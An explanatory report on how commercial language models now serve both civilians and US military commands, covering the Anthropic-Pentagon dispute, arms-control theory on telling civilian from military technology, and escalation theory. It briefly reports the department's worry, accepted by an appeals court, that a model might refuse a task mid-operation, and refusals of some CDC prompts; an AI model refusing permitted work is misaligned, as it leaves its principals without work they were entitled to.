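# Misperception and escalation risk when the same AI models serve civilians and military commands

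## How the same AI models came to serve civilians and military commands

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text. They can answer questions, write, and carry out tasks when connected to other software. Companies built the best-known ones for the public and for business. Since 2024 the United States military has adopted the same families of models. Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google, ChatGPT from OpenAI and Grok from xAI now all have versions for American government or military users. Much of the military use is office work, but some of it appears to involve intelligence and targeting in war. The question for international security is whether this sharing makes states misread one another's intentions or actions, and whether such a misreading could start or widen a war.

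### Terms

A general-purpose model is an AI model built to do many kinds of tasks. Claude, for instance, can draft a business letter and summarize a foreign intelligence report. A general-purpose model is dual-use if civilian and military users work with the same version or lightly adapted versions of it. Command functions are the tasks that lead to a military order: gathering and judging intelligence, planning, choosing targets, deciding, and transmitting the decision. They include ranking possible targets for a commander but not writing a purchase order, even if both are done with the same chatbot.

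The other terms come from the study of crises between states. Misperception is a wrong belief about another state's intentions, capabilities or actions, as when a government mistakes its neighbour's annual military exercise for the start of an invasion. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. For example, a country buys missiles because it fears attack, and its rival, seeing only the missiles, buys more of its own. Crisis stability is the degree to which both sides in a crisis lack a reason, real or perceived, to strike first. It is low if each side keeps its bombers on a few open airfields that the other could quickly destroy.

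Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side's deliberate act widens a conflict because the other side sees it as escalatory, which the first side did not expect. For example, a state might bomb a radar to protect its own aircraft, and an enemy that relies on that radar for warning of nuclear attack might take the raid for the start of one. The attacker meant to hit the radar but misjudged what losing it would mean to the enemy.

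### What civilian and military users can share

When people say an army uses "the same AI" as the public, they may mean that the two share a model, the company that maintains it, the data centres that run it, or the user interface. An army can share one of these with civilians and keep the others separate.

Among AI models, Claude has the most detailed public account, which comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out facts that neither side disputed. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a line of models dedicated to national security users. Anthropic protects the public version of Claude through training, safeguards that detect harmful activity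 in real time and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept.

Claude Gov has less of this protection. Its monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Its usage policy is also looser and permits analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. The difference had practical effects in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version and it refused some prompts.

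Anthropic has not disclosed how much the underlying networks of Claude and Claude Gov differ. Judge Lin noted that language models can pick up skewed or mistaken judgments from their training data. Two versions that share much of their training would probably share many of the same faults, and a fault that wastes an hour of a civilian user's time could do much more harm in military use.

Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. From then on, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot access the model, alter it, shut it down or read the Pentagon's prompts. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can improve it only by training a replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before it goes into operational use. Anthropic's influence therefore comes through training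 and the contract. A foreign government would be wrong to think that Anthropic's engineers were steering Claude during an American operation, though Pentagon officials raised a similar fear in March 2026.

Data centres are the hardest part to see from outside. In late 2026 Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5.2, a cybersecurity model, available through GovCloud, a region of Amazon's cloud for government work. Vetted US public-sector security teams can use it there, and approved customers can use it on data covered by American arms-export rules, as unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported. Amazon also sells computing to ordinary businesses, so the same operator can serve a shop and a defence agency. Even with a separate region for government work, outsiders can tell little about which building does what.

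The same model can be used through different interfaces. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, staff choose among chatbots much as a member of the public would. In the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that officers use for battlefield analysis, a language model is one component, so someone who knows Claude from a web page might not recognise it there.

### The Pentagon's adoption of commercial models

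American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Over the following year the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The current purchasing policy dates from 9 January 2026, when Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the department's AI strategy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts the clause cannot prohibit lawful uses, so foreign observers can no longer tell from its public usage policy what the American military may do with its model.

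GenAI.mil is the broadest deployment. It opened in December 2025 with a special version of Gemini, which staff may use for controlled unclassified information, and later added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, according to the Air Force's Personnel Center (*ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, counted 80,000 AI users in December and 1.5 million users of the platform by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). The department's count was 1.7 million by about the start of September, in a workforce of 3 million that includes civilians (Fortune, 2026).

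These official figures show how widely the Department of War has distributed GenAI.mil, but not how much any model is used in command work. The department's mid-year figure covers more than 1.6 million people who "have used" the platform, so a person who tried it once counts as much as a daily user. Those people wrote "tens of millions" of prompts in six months, or between a dozen and sixty each, so average use was light, though some offices may use the platform heavily. Gemini is also not cleared for classified material, which normally includes wartime target lists.

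The evidence for that deeper use concerns Claude and varies in quality. The strongest is a memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March 2026 to justify action against Anthropic. He complained that the company's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in "our warfighting systems" during active military operations, and so conceded that the technology was in those systems. He based the complaint on a remark by one Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to the use in question.

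A named official has come close to confirming that the US military used Anthropic products in its war with Iran in the spring of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that it would take more than a month to begin moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran. The words about Iran are the reporter's paraphrase of Stanley. According to the headline of Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military has also confirmed that it used such tools and has maintained that humans make the final decisions, but the phrase "advanced AI tools" does not identify a model or a task.

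The claim that Claude helped with targeting rests on unnamed sources. According to McNamee in the business outlet Capital Brief, the Washington Post's sources said Claude was part of Maven, which used classified data to provide real-time targeting and to rank targets in Iran. Colonel Arlon Smith of the US Marine Corps later told the defence publisher Janes, in an interview on 20 March, that the Corps would not use Claude as part of Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). His statement is consistent with the Post's account but does not prove it. The evidence that Claude was used in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, is even weaker. Al Jazeera reported that the military had used Claude in the operation, and the Romanian newspaper Adevărul repeated the report in guarded terms in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon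 și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

Claude's role in either operation remains undisclosed. Scientific American described its work for the department as summarising information and noted that it cannot pull a trigger. That is a fair correction to the more lurid accounts, but a summary can shape a decision to fire. Judging the risk would require figures on how often officers corrected the model's output and how often they passed it on unchanged, and neither is public.

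### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The contract dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. The restrictions were only contractual, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

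On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He warned that otherwise the department would declare it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. In early March the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

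Anthropic challenged both designations and won one case. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for the company on the designation under a defence procurement law, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court did not contest Judge Lin's view that the procurement law requires a bad motive, but held that the supply chain act does not.

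The government had by then given up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explained that the majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also accepted as reasonable the department's worry that a model might refuse a task during an operation and that people might die as a result. Such refusals bear directly on misperception, because a commander who cannot predict when or why a model will refuse has an unreliable picture of his own forces, and a foreign intelligence service would find the same behaviour even harder to interpret.

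The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because that court reversed rulings that favored the executive in three earlier cases.

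Meanwhile the department has gone ahead with the removal. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported Michael's confirmation that 90% of the department's classified AI work had left Anthropic by 10 September. A day later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported the plan to move the rest by October. It is unclear whether the department met that date. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael was asked whether the department used Claude at all. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities", which leaves room for other uses. In April, according to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun to deploy an earlier Mythos model.

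The dispute has changed which company supplies the Pentagon, but the department still depends on general-purpose models from civilian firms. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), and by September officials were describing early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These limits appear to overlap with the two that Anthropic would not give up, but the company's summary does not make clear how they fit with an "any lawful use" clause.

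### Other states

The clearest recent case outside the United States is Poland, whose defence ministry signed a five-year deal for Maven, worth about $300 million, on 27 November 2026. The defence minister said that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces, according to Banner & Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter about Palantir. The contract is official, but nobody has published an independent check of the minister's assurance. By buying Maven, Poland will share a supplier and an interface with the American military. NATO's Allied Command Operations also uses Maven. Nobody has disclosed which language model, if any, the Polish version will run, so it is unclear whether Poland will also share a dual-use model with the public.

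Public evidence of military use is weaker for China than for the United States. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers at institutes with ties to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download, to answer military questions. In 2025 Reuters reported on Chinese military procurement notices that mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot is open to the public. This reporting shows that researchers have tried such models and that military units have wanted them, but it does not establish that a commercial model performs command functions in the Chinese military today.

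This imbalance exists partly because a supplier sued the US government, and a judge recorded who could alter the model and who could read the prompts. There is no equivalent source for China, so the thin Chinese record is not evidence that the Chinese military makes less use of such models or uses them more carefully.

### Two ways to misread

A state could overestimate or underestimate another state's military use of AI. An analyst in a foreign capital might see 1.7 million American users and conclude that software now runs the American chain of command, or might mistake a commercial data centre for a military headquarters. That second mistake has mattered in practice since Iran attacked Amazon data centres in 2026. Conversely, a government might mistake a system that is helping to choose targets for office software.

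In the other error, a state misreads the world because its own AI misled it. A model might invent a detail in an intelligence summary or state a doubtful inference as fact, and an officer might pass it upward without enough checking. The false intelligence report on a Chinese ship in 2026 raises this concern. The adversary need not have seen or misunderstood anything for this error to occur. The two errors call for different evidence, since the first depends on what outsiders can observe and the second on what models produce and how people treat it. Both errors could occur in a single crisis if one government acts on a false report from its own model and the other, unaware of the report, looks for a deliberate reason behind the act.

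## Theories of why civilian and military use are hard to tell apart

### From offence and defence to civilian and military

A government that wants to know whether a rival is preparing for war has to judge from what it can see, such as weapons, factories and military exercises. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that the security dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, and also when defensive forces look different from offensive ones.

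There are four kinds of world, depending on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones. In the safest, defence has the advantage and countries can protect themselves with forts, which their neighbours can see are not a means of invasion. In the most dangerous, attack has the advantage and everyone relies on the same tanks, so a country that only wants protection has to buy what an aggressor would buy. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article on this argument, the security dilemma explains how states with compatible goals can still end up at war.

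Jervis compared military forces with one another, and computers fit badly into his scheme. In *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper on general-purpose models and international security, Hickey (2024) asked whether a state should read a rival's computing power as offensive or defensive, and found the question hard to define. He argues that an observer first has to establish whether the computers serve the military at all, a point he credits to the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who made it in 2019 about nuclear programmes that adopt 3D printing.

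Volpe started from the fact that a plant enriching uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. A country that builds one for energy still moves closer to a weapon, and its neighbours' reaction depends on whether they can tell what the plant is for. He reasoned that a new technology makes this problem worse if it both makes weapons easier to produce and obscures the purpose. 3D printing might have the second effect, because a factory can switch from reactor parts to weapon parts without retooling. But the machines also keep digital records, which inspectors could use to confirm peaceful use.

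Commercial AI services could in principle offer the same kind of reassurance because they can also keep records. But even Anthropic cannot see the records that Claude Gov's monitor keeps, and a foreign government presumably cannot either. Volpe presented his argument as a set of hypotheses and did not test them.

### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) developed the idea into a theory of arms control in *Dual Use Deception*. Every arms control treaty faces a conflict between checking compliance and protecting secrets. Each side needs enough information to catch the other cheating, but inspectors who see that much may also learn things that would help their country in a war. Vaynman and Volpe argue that some technologies make this conflict much worse than others.

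Distinguishability, the ease of telling military from civilian use, determines how much checking a treaty needs. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

- Physical properties: a battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, while some biological agents are microscopic and serve both medicine and warfare.
- Development pathway: some products need separate military equipment and techniques, while others come off the same production line.
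- Doctrine and deployment: by the 1970s the superpowers kept their nuclear missiles in underground silos at isolated sites and launched civilian rockets from above-ground pads.
- Speed of conversion: if turning a civilian asset into a military one takes years, outsiders have years in which to notice.

A dual-use model scores badly on at least three of these criteria. It is a set of files, so it has no outward shape, and its civilian and military versions may share most of their training. Conversion to military use can also be quick. Within a few months of moving to drop Claude, the Pentagon was testing other civilian models for classified systems. Deployment is a partial exception because the United States announces some of its military use, although outsiders can learn little about command functions from the user counts for GenAI.mil.

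The theory's other variable, integration, determines how much inspectors could harm the state they inspect. Integration rises when a technology has many uses and each additional use is cheap. Suppose two states agree to limit armed drones, and inspectors visit a civilian drone factory to check that it makes none. They would also see how many military drones of other kinds the country could build in wartime, and where to bomb the production line. They might also learn trade secrets about batteries. Nuclear technology is far less integrated. An inspector in a power reactor learns little about tanks or aircraft, which helps explain why so many states let inspectors in.

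Vaynman and Volpe score integration separately for the armed forces and the economy, since the two can differ. For example, chemical weapons have a narrow military role, but the chemical industry supplies almost every sector of the economy. General-purpose models are highly integrated into the economy, and the Pentagon's adoption of them since 2024 has increased their integration into the armed forces.

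### The record of arms control

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe assembled a data set of 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with since the industrial revolution. Some technologies' characteristics changed over time, so the data set contains 29 episodes. The table sorts the episodes by the two variables.

| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 episodes: space technology until 1970 and long-range rockets after 1970. The superpowers reached agreements on both. | 16 episodes, among them warships, aircraft and artillery. States reached many agreements, usually with no inspections or tightly restricted ones. |
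| Hard to distinguish | 6 episodes. States reached agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, but none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States reached one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. |

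Vaynman and Volpe call the lower right cell the "dead zone". Agreements failed there for almost every technology because states needed intrusive inspections to detect cheating but could not accept what the inspectors would learn.

The counts are weaker evidence than they look. States failed to agree in four of the five episodes in the dead zone, but they also failed in three of the six where the technology was hard to distinguish and narrowly used. With so few cases, recoding one would change the comparison. Historians could also dispute the coding, because whoever scores a technology usually already knows whether a treaty followed.

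The negotiating records are more persuasive, especially where a technology changed from one type to another. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and space programme, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites with extensive support buildings. American intelligence could tell them apart, the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Better spy satellites and a more even nuclear balance also helped. But Vaynman and Volpe argue that American intelligence analysts at the time attributed their improved ability to tell the rockets apart to changes in how the rockets looked.

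Civilian and military space technology became harder to tell apart over time. Early satellites had few functions, and American analysts thought that the Soviets would find it very hard to hide a bomb in orbit. In the 1970s spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans insisted that it was civilian but could not find a way for the Soviets to verify this. Negotiations failed in 1978–79, in 1981–82 and again in 1987–89.

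The talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and in June of that year the same two governments had signed a treaty on long-range missiles. The political relationship was the same in both negotiations, so the difference in technology is a better candidate than the worsening Cold War for explaining the difference in outcome.

Vaynman and Volpe's data set contains no AI cases. It covers only weapons and the platforms that carry them, and leaves out components, production tools and anything that only improves a weapon's performance. As a check, they scored some of the excluded technologies. They rated semiconductors and high-performance computers as widely integrated, with civilian and military uses that are hard to tell apart, and no treaty limits either technology. Including them would have unduly favored the theory, because states had little reason to limit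 them anyway. Their forecast that controls on military AI will fail is therefore an extrapolation from other technologies, of which cyber weapons are probably the most similar to AI. They expect that any sign of military purpose would lie deep in the software, which no state would let a rival inspect.

### Hickey's four stages

Hickey, who was at OpenAI when he wrote the paper in July 2024, applied this theory to general-purpose models, which he calls foundation models. He observed that distinguishability can change between a model's training and its use, and he rated it at four stages: inputs, capabilities, system use cases and deployment. He gives reasons for his ratings but no scoring method, so another analyst might rate some stages differently.

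The inputs to a model are data, algorithms and computing power. He rates data low as a sign of military use, because the text that teaches a model to write also prepares it to summarise intelligence. Fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks, uses a smaller data set that can reveal more. A collection of satellite pictures of missile launchers, for example, would be hard to explain as a business purchase. But fine-tuning is cheap, and a state can do it late and in secret. He rates algorithms very low, because companies guard the details and a finished model fits in files small enough to move unnoticed.

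Computing power gets the best rating of the three, low to medium. A single Dutch company, ASML, made the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, so outsiders could trace where those machines went. Training a large model also uses a lot of electricity and water and gives off heat, which satellites and other sensors might detect. An observer could infer from these signs that somebody is training a model, but not whether the customer is civilian or military.

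Hickey describes what makes civilian and military AI capabilities harder to tell apart, instead of assigning them a fixed level of distinguishability. They become less distinguishable as models generalise better and learn more about sensitive fields such as biology. Long-term planning, for instance, is useful to both a retailer and a military command. Distinguishability also falls when outsiders are unsure what a model can do. An adversary can estimate a missile's range, but even a model's developer has to discover some of its abilities by testing, and armed forces usually test in secret.

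At the stage of system use cases, where developers connect the model to software, sensors or machines, the ratings are highest for hardware and medium for software. Hickey's example of revealing hardware is Aegis, an American system for defence against short- and medium-range missiles. By his account, Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in 2009 because it would do little against Russian missiles. Moscow could infer something about the system's purpose from its narrow abilities. A model offers less of this reassurance, because one that can predict the path of one kind of missile may also be able to predict the paths of others. The interceptor attached to it would still have a limited range.

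Software reveals less, since whether a system is civilian or military depends on who uses it. He also gives a medium rating to the "information environment," the quality of the evidence states use to judge one another. Models make false documents and images easier to produce. They can also help analysts search large volumes of satellite and sensor data, so a deceiver would have to fake every type of data consistently. He leaves open which effect is larger.

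At the last stage, deployment, civilian and military use are easier to tell apart if armed forces and civilians use different specialised models, and harder if civilian progress carries over into military ability. A small drone needs a fast model that can run on board, unlike an office assistant, but military and civilian needs are much closer for research or war planning. Hickey expresses the carry-over as a ratio. If a civilian improvement of 10% brings a military improvement of 9%, the ratio is 0.9, and outsiders can infer a good deal about an army from its country's chatbots but cannot treat those chatbots as harmless. If the military gain is only 1%, the ratio is 0.1. He does not say how to measure either percentage.

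### Which of the 2024 assumptions still hold

Hickey judged in 2024 that this ratio was low and that military integration of such models was very limited. The claim about integration is out of date for the United States, given the spread of GenAI.mil and the use of Claude in classified work. The ratio remains unknown. Wide adoption shows that officers find the models useful, but not how much a better civilian model improves an army's performance.

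He also wrote that all companies producing frontier models, the most capable ones, were American, and that this limited the military settings in which the models might appear. That is no longer a safe assumption, because DeepSeek is Chinese and Chinese military units have wanted its models. Whether a given DeepSeek model counts as "frontier" depends on the definition, but this matters little for misperception, since a less capable model can still help with a targeting list. Being American has also done little to keep companies' models out of military use, as the American military readily became a customer.

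The paper suggested that company rules could help. If a developer publishes and enforces rules on what its customers may do, outsiders learn something about likely military use, and the developer's restraint helps keep civilian models out of war. Hickey's employer had an interest in this view because the view credits AI companies with a role in keeping the peace, although that does not make the argument wrong. The argument is weaker now because Claude Gov's looser rules and the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause have made public usage policies a poor guide to military use.

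His expectation about chips also looks doubtful. He thought that military systems would mostly run on older, sturdier chips, so the hardware would partly indicate its purpose. This may still be true of drones and missiles. But command functions consist largely of desk work, and staff officers who query a model through a government region of a commercial cloud do not need rugged chips.

Other parts of his analysis remain accurate. He considered the models too unreliable for many military tasks, and in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive gave the same reason for refusing to support autonomous warfare. He also described the specific military uses in the United States and China as opaque, which is still largely true despite the Anthropic lawsuit. On balance, the changes since 2024 strengthen his central argument, because the separations he relied on have mostly weakened.

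### Dangers from civilian AI alone

These theories are about civilian technology that might conceal a military purpose, but civilian AI can also affect relations between states when it has no such purpose. In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a November 2025 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink distinguish three types of harm: harm from deliberate misuse, harm from accidents, and structural harm, which comes from the way AI changes economies and the balance of power.

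A developer's intentions may not show an outside observer how its product is being used. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, publicly opposes the use of its products as weapons, yet both states and armed groups have flown them in war, on a massive scale in Ukraine. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that criminals had used Claude to choose which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. A year earlier, Hickey had described models as very limited in their ability to inflict harm. Neither company wanted these uses, so a government that relied on the maker's policy to judge what a product was used for would have been wrong in both cases.

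Civilian AI could worsen a misperception by accident, through its effect on public information. Chatbots produce errors that spread online, and people may come to trust official statements less. Boulanin and colleagues describe a scenario in which a cyber incident then paralyses much of a country's economy, and the government finds it harder to steer public opinion about who was to blame and to calm demands for retaliation. The scenario is plausible, but they cite no crisis in which it happened.

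People disagree over whether companies should release advanced models for anyone to download, and either choice carries structural risks. Open release gives foreign armed forces the same tools, which they can use to improve weapons faster. Restricting access can make other states feel inferior and respond with commercial or military measures. Boulanin and colleagues find both arguments plausible and cite evidence for each: people have already misused open models, and China responded to US restrictions on AI chip exports with measures that included a United Nations resolution criticising such controls. A decision to release or restrict a civilian model can therefore look like a move in a military contest.

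Invited experts surveyed for the report also rated their worry about misuse from 0 to 5. Fourteen of 15 gave the highest score to political uses such as deception and surveillance, nine of 15 to cyberattacks, and one of 14 to physical attacks. The group was tiny and chosen by the organisers, so the figures describe only those who took part. They do suggest that specialists in civilian AI and peace worry more about corrupted information, where misperception would probably begin, than about physical attacks.

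### How much a sign should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the idea of distinguishability precise. Imagine that an intelligence analyst finds a large new computing site abroad. From past experience she gives a 20% probability that it supports military command and 80% that it is purely civilian. She then notices a sign, such as a heavy-duty power connection, which 90% of military sites have but so do 60% of civilian ones. All the numbers here are invented for illustration. The rule gives:

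P(military | sign) = (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

In a hypothetical group of 100 sites, 18 of the 20 military sites and 48 of the 80 civilian sites have a heavy-duty power connection. Only 18 of the 66 sites with the connection are military, so an analyst who sees one learns very little, even though nearly every military site has it.

Now suppose that the sign is a secure cable to a known military headquarters, found at 90% of military sites and 5% of civilian ones:

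P(military | sign) = (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 82%

The two calculations use the same share of military sites with the sign and differ only in how often civilian sites show it. As AI spreads and more ordinary companies build large computing sites, signs that once pointed to a government programme become common and lose their value as evidence.

Weak evidence also leaves old suspicions in place. A second analyst, from a country with bad memories of this neighbour, might start at 60% instead of 20%. After seeing the power connection, she would be at 69% and the first analyst at 27%, still about 40 points apart. The cable would bring them to 96% and 82%, so they would agree on what the site probably is. When civilian and military use are hard to tell apart, a state's opinion of its rival will therefore depend mostly on what it already believed.

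Analysts can also count the same evidence more than once. Three independent signs as weak as the power connection would raise the first analyst's estimate from 20% to 46%. But a big power supply, large cooling towers and a bulk order of chips all follow from the site doing a lot of computing, so an analyst who treated them as independent would be more confident than the evidence justifies.

Dual-use models undermine the example's assumption that each site is either military or civilian. A commercial data centre may serve a hospital and an army headquarters in the same hour, and the share of military work may change the next day. Neither label is correct for such a site, so the analyst would do better to ask how much military work it does and how important that work is.

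### From distrust to war

Vaynman and Volpe set out to explain whether states can agree to limit a technology, but states that fail to agree do not necessarily go to war. The superpowers failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons and remained suspicious of each other's spacecraft, but they did not fight over them. Motor vehicles, like cyber weapons, fall in the dead zone, and no treaty limits them, yet few people would say that the difficulty of telling an army lorry from a delivery lorry causes wars.

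Volpe's 2019 argument about conflict depended on the fact that a nuclear weapon can change the balance of power overnight, which lorries rarely do. If a rival is about to acquire the bomb, a government may prefer to attack now rather than face a stronger enemy later. It is uncertain whether any comparable moment exists for general-purpose models, but a government that believed it did might reason the same way, even if it was mistaken about the technology.

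A government's decision to attack a site depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on how likely the site is to be military. Suppose that wrongly attacking a civilian site would be four times as bad as leaving a military one alone. An attack would then make sense only if the probability that the site is military were above 80%, so an observer who put it at 27% would hold back. If war has already begun and leaving a military site alone has become four times as bad as attacking a civilian one, the threshold falls to 20%. The same observer would now have a reason to attack, even though she has learned nothing new about the site.

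## Theories of escalation through shared command systems

Many of the radars, satellites and communication links that armed forces need in a conventional war also help to control nuclear weapons, and scholars of nuclear strategy have long worried about attacks on them. Their work is the most developed account of how a misreading could widen a war, but it concerns nuclear forces, and only part of it applies to AI models that civilians and commanders share.

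### Posen on conventional war

In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen asked what would happen if a conventional war began to damage one side's nuclear forces, for example when an air force bombs a radar that also warns of nuclear attack. The attacker thinks it is fighting a conventional campaign, while the defender becomes less able to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

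Posen thought that the defender might then use nuclear weapons, in anything from a limited demonstration to a full-scale attack on the enemy's nuclear forces. He also thought that a government afraid of losing its nuclear weapons might put them on alert or let lower-ranking officers launch them, and that either step would make an accidental launch more likely.

### Why one command system serves both kinds of force

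In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) argued that conventional and cyber weapons increasingly threaten command systems, including satellites, radars and communication links, that serve both nuclear and conventional operations. He calls this entanglement, meaning that two kinds of capability are so mixed that an attack on one also threatens the other.

American early-warning satellites, for instance, would detect a nuclear attack but also direct defences against conventional missiles. Russian radars that warn of nuclear attack also track objects in space, which could help Russia shoot down American satellites. China's air-defence radars protect both nuclear and conventional forces.

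Cost is one reason for this sharing. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, wrote that cost-cutting after the Cold War left the American nuclear command system with fewer backups, and that too little is public to say whether the same happened in Russia and China. A Carnegie Endowment volume attributes Russia's habit of basing nuclear and general-purpose forces together to economic and administrative convenience, and rejects the idea that Moscow did it to shield the conventional forces. China's motives may be more mixed. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, suggested that Beijing might resist separating its forces partly because mixing them discourages American attacks.

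Sharing matters more because China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan attacks on these systems in a conventional war. Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, uses the term "incidental attack" for a strike meant to weaken an opponent's conventional operations that also weakens its nuclear ones. He describes three ways such a strike could lead to escalation.

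### Acton's three mechanisms

**Crisis instability.** Suppose the United States and Russia are fighting a conventional war, and American commanders destroy Russian radars to stop Russia from tracking and attacking American satellites. Those radars also warn of nuclear attack, so Russian leaders think the raid is the start of a campaign against their nuclear forces. They move mobile missiles out of their bases and put bombers on alert, so that more of them would survive an attack. American intelligence officers see the missiles moving and conclude that Russia is preparing to use them first.

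Acton and colleagues describe a faster form of escalation. If the United States attacked Russia's early-warning satellites, Russia might begin the launch sequence for its long-range missiles so that it could fire them at very short notice if its radars were also destroyed or detected incoming missiles. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but many foreign officials doubt the promise and could mistake the dispersal of Chinese missiles for preparations to fire.

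Attacks on other targets can cause the same fear. A navy that hunts submarines may be unable to show that it is targeting only conventionally armed ones. China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an American strike on what looked like a conventional unit could destroy nuclear weapons.

**Misinterpreted warning.** In this scenario, the United States misreads an attack. Russia fires conventional missiles at targets in Europe, and American missile defences shoot many of them down. Russia then attacks the American early-warning system that guides those defences so that more of its missiles get through. Because the same system would help to intercept a small nuclear strike on the United States, American leaders may conclude that Russia is preparing one. That belief could lead to escalation even if they do not fear losing their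 own nuclear forces, which Acton and colleagues considered safe from a Chinese or Russian first strike for the time being.

**The damage-limitation window.** American strategy includes plans to reduce the harm from a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles before launch and intercepting others in flight. Both tasks require good intelligence, especially for finding missiles that move by road. If China started to disable the satellites that provide this intelligence during a conventional war, American leaders might not think a nuclear attack was imminent, but they would fear being unable to find the missiles if the war later turned nuclear. They would therefore be tempted to act while they could still find them.

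Acton later added a preface because readers had thought he meant that these American operations would work. He thinks they would almost certainly fail, and that Russia and China would keep enough weapons to retaliate. But political leaders may not know this, or may be unwilling to give up the option in a large war. A false belief about their own country's abilities could therefore start the escalation.

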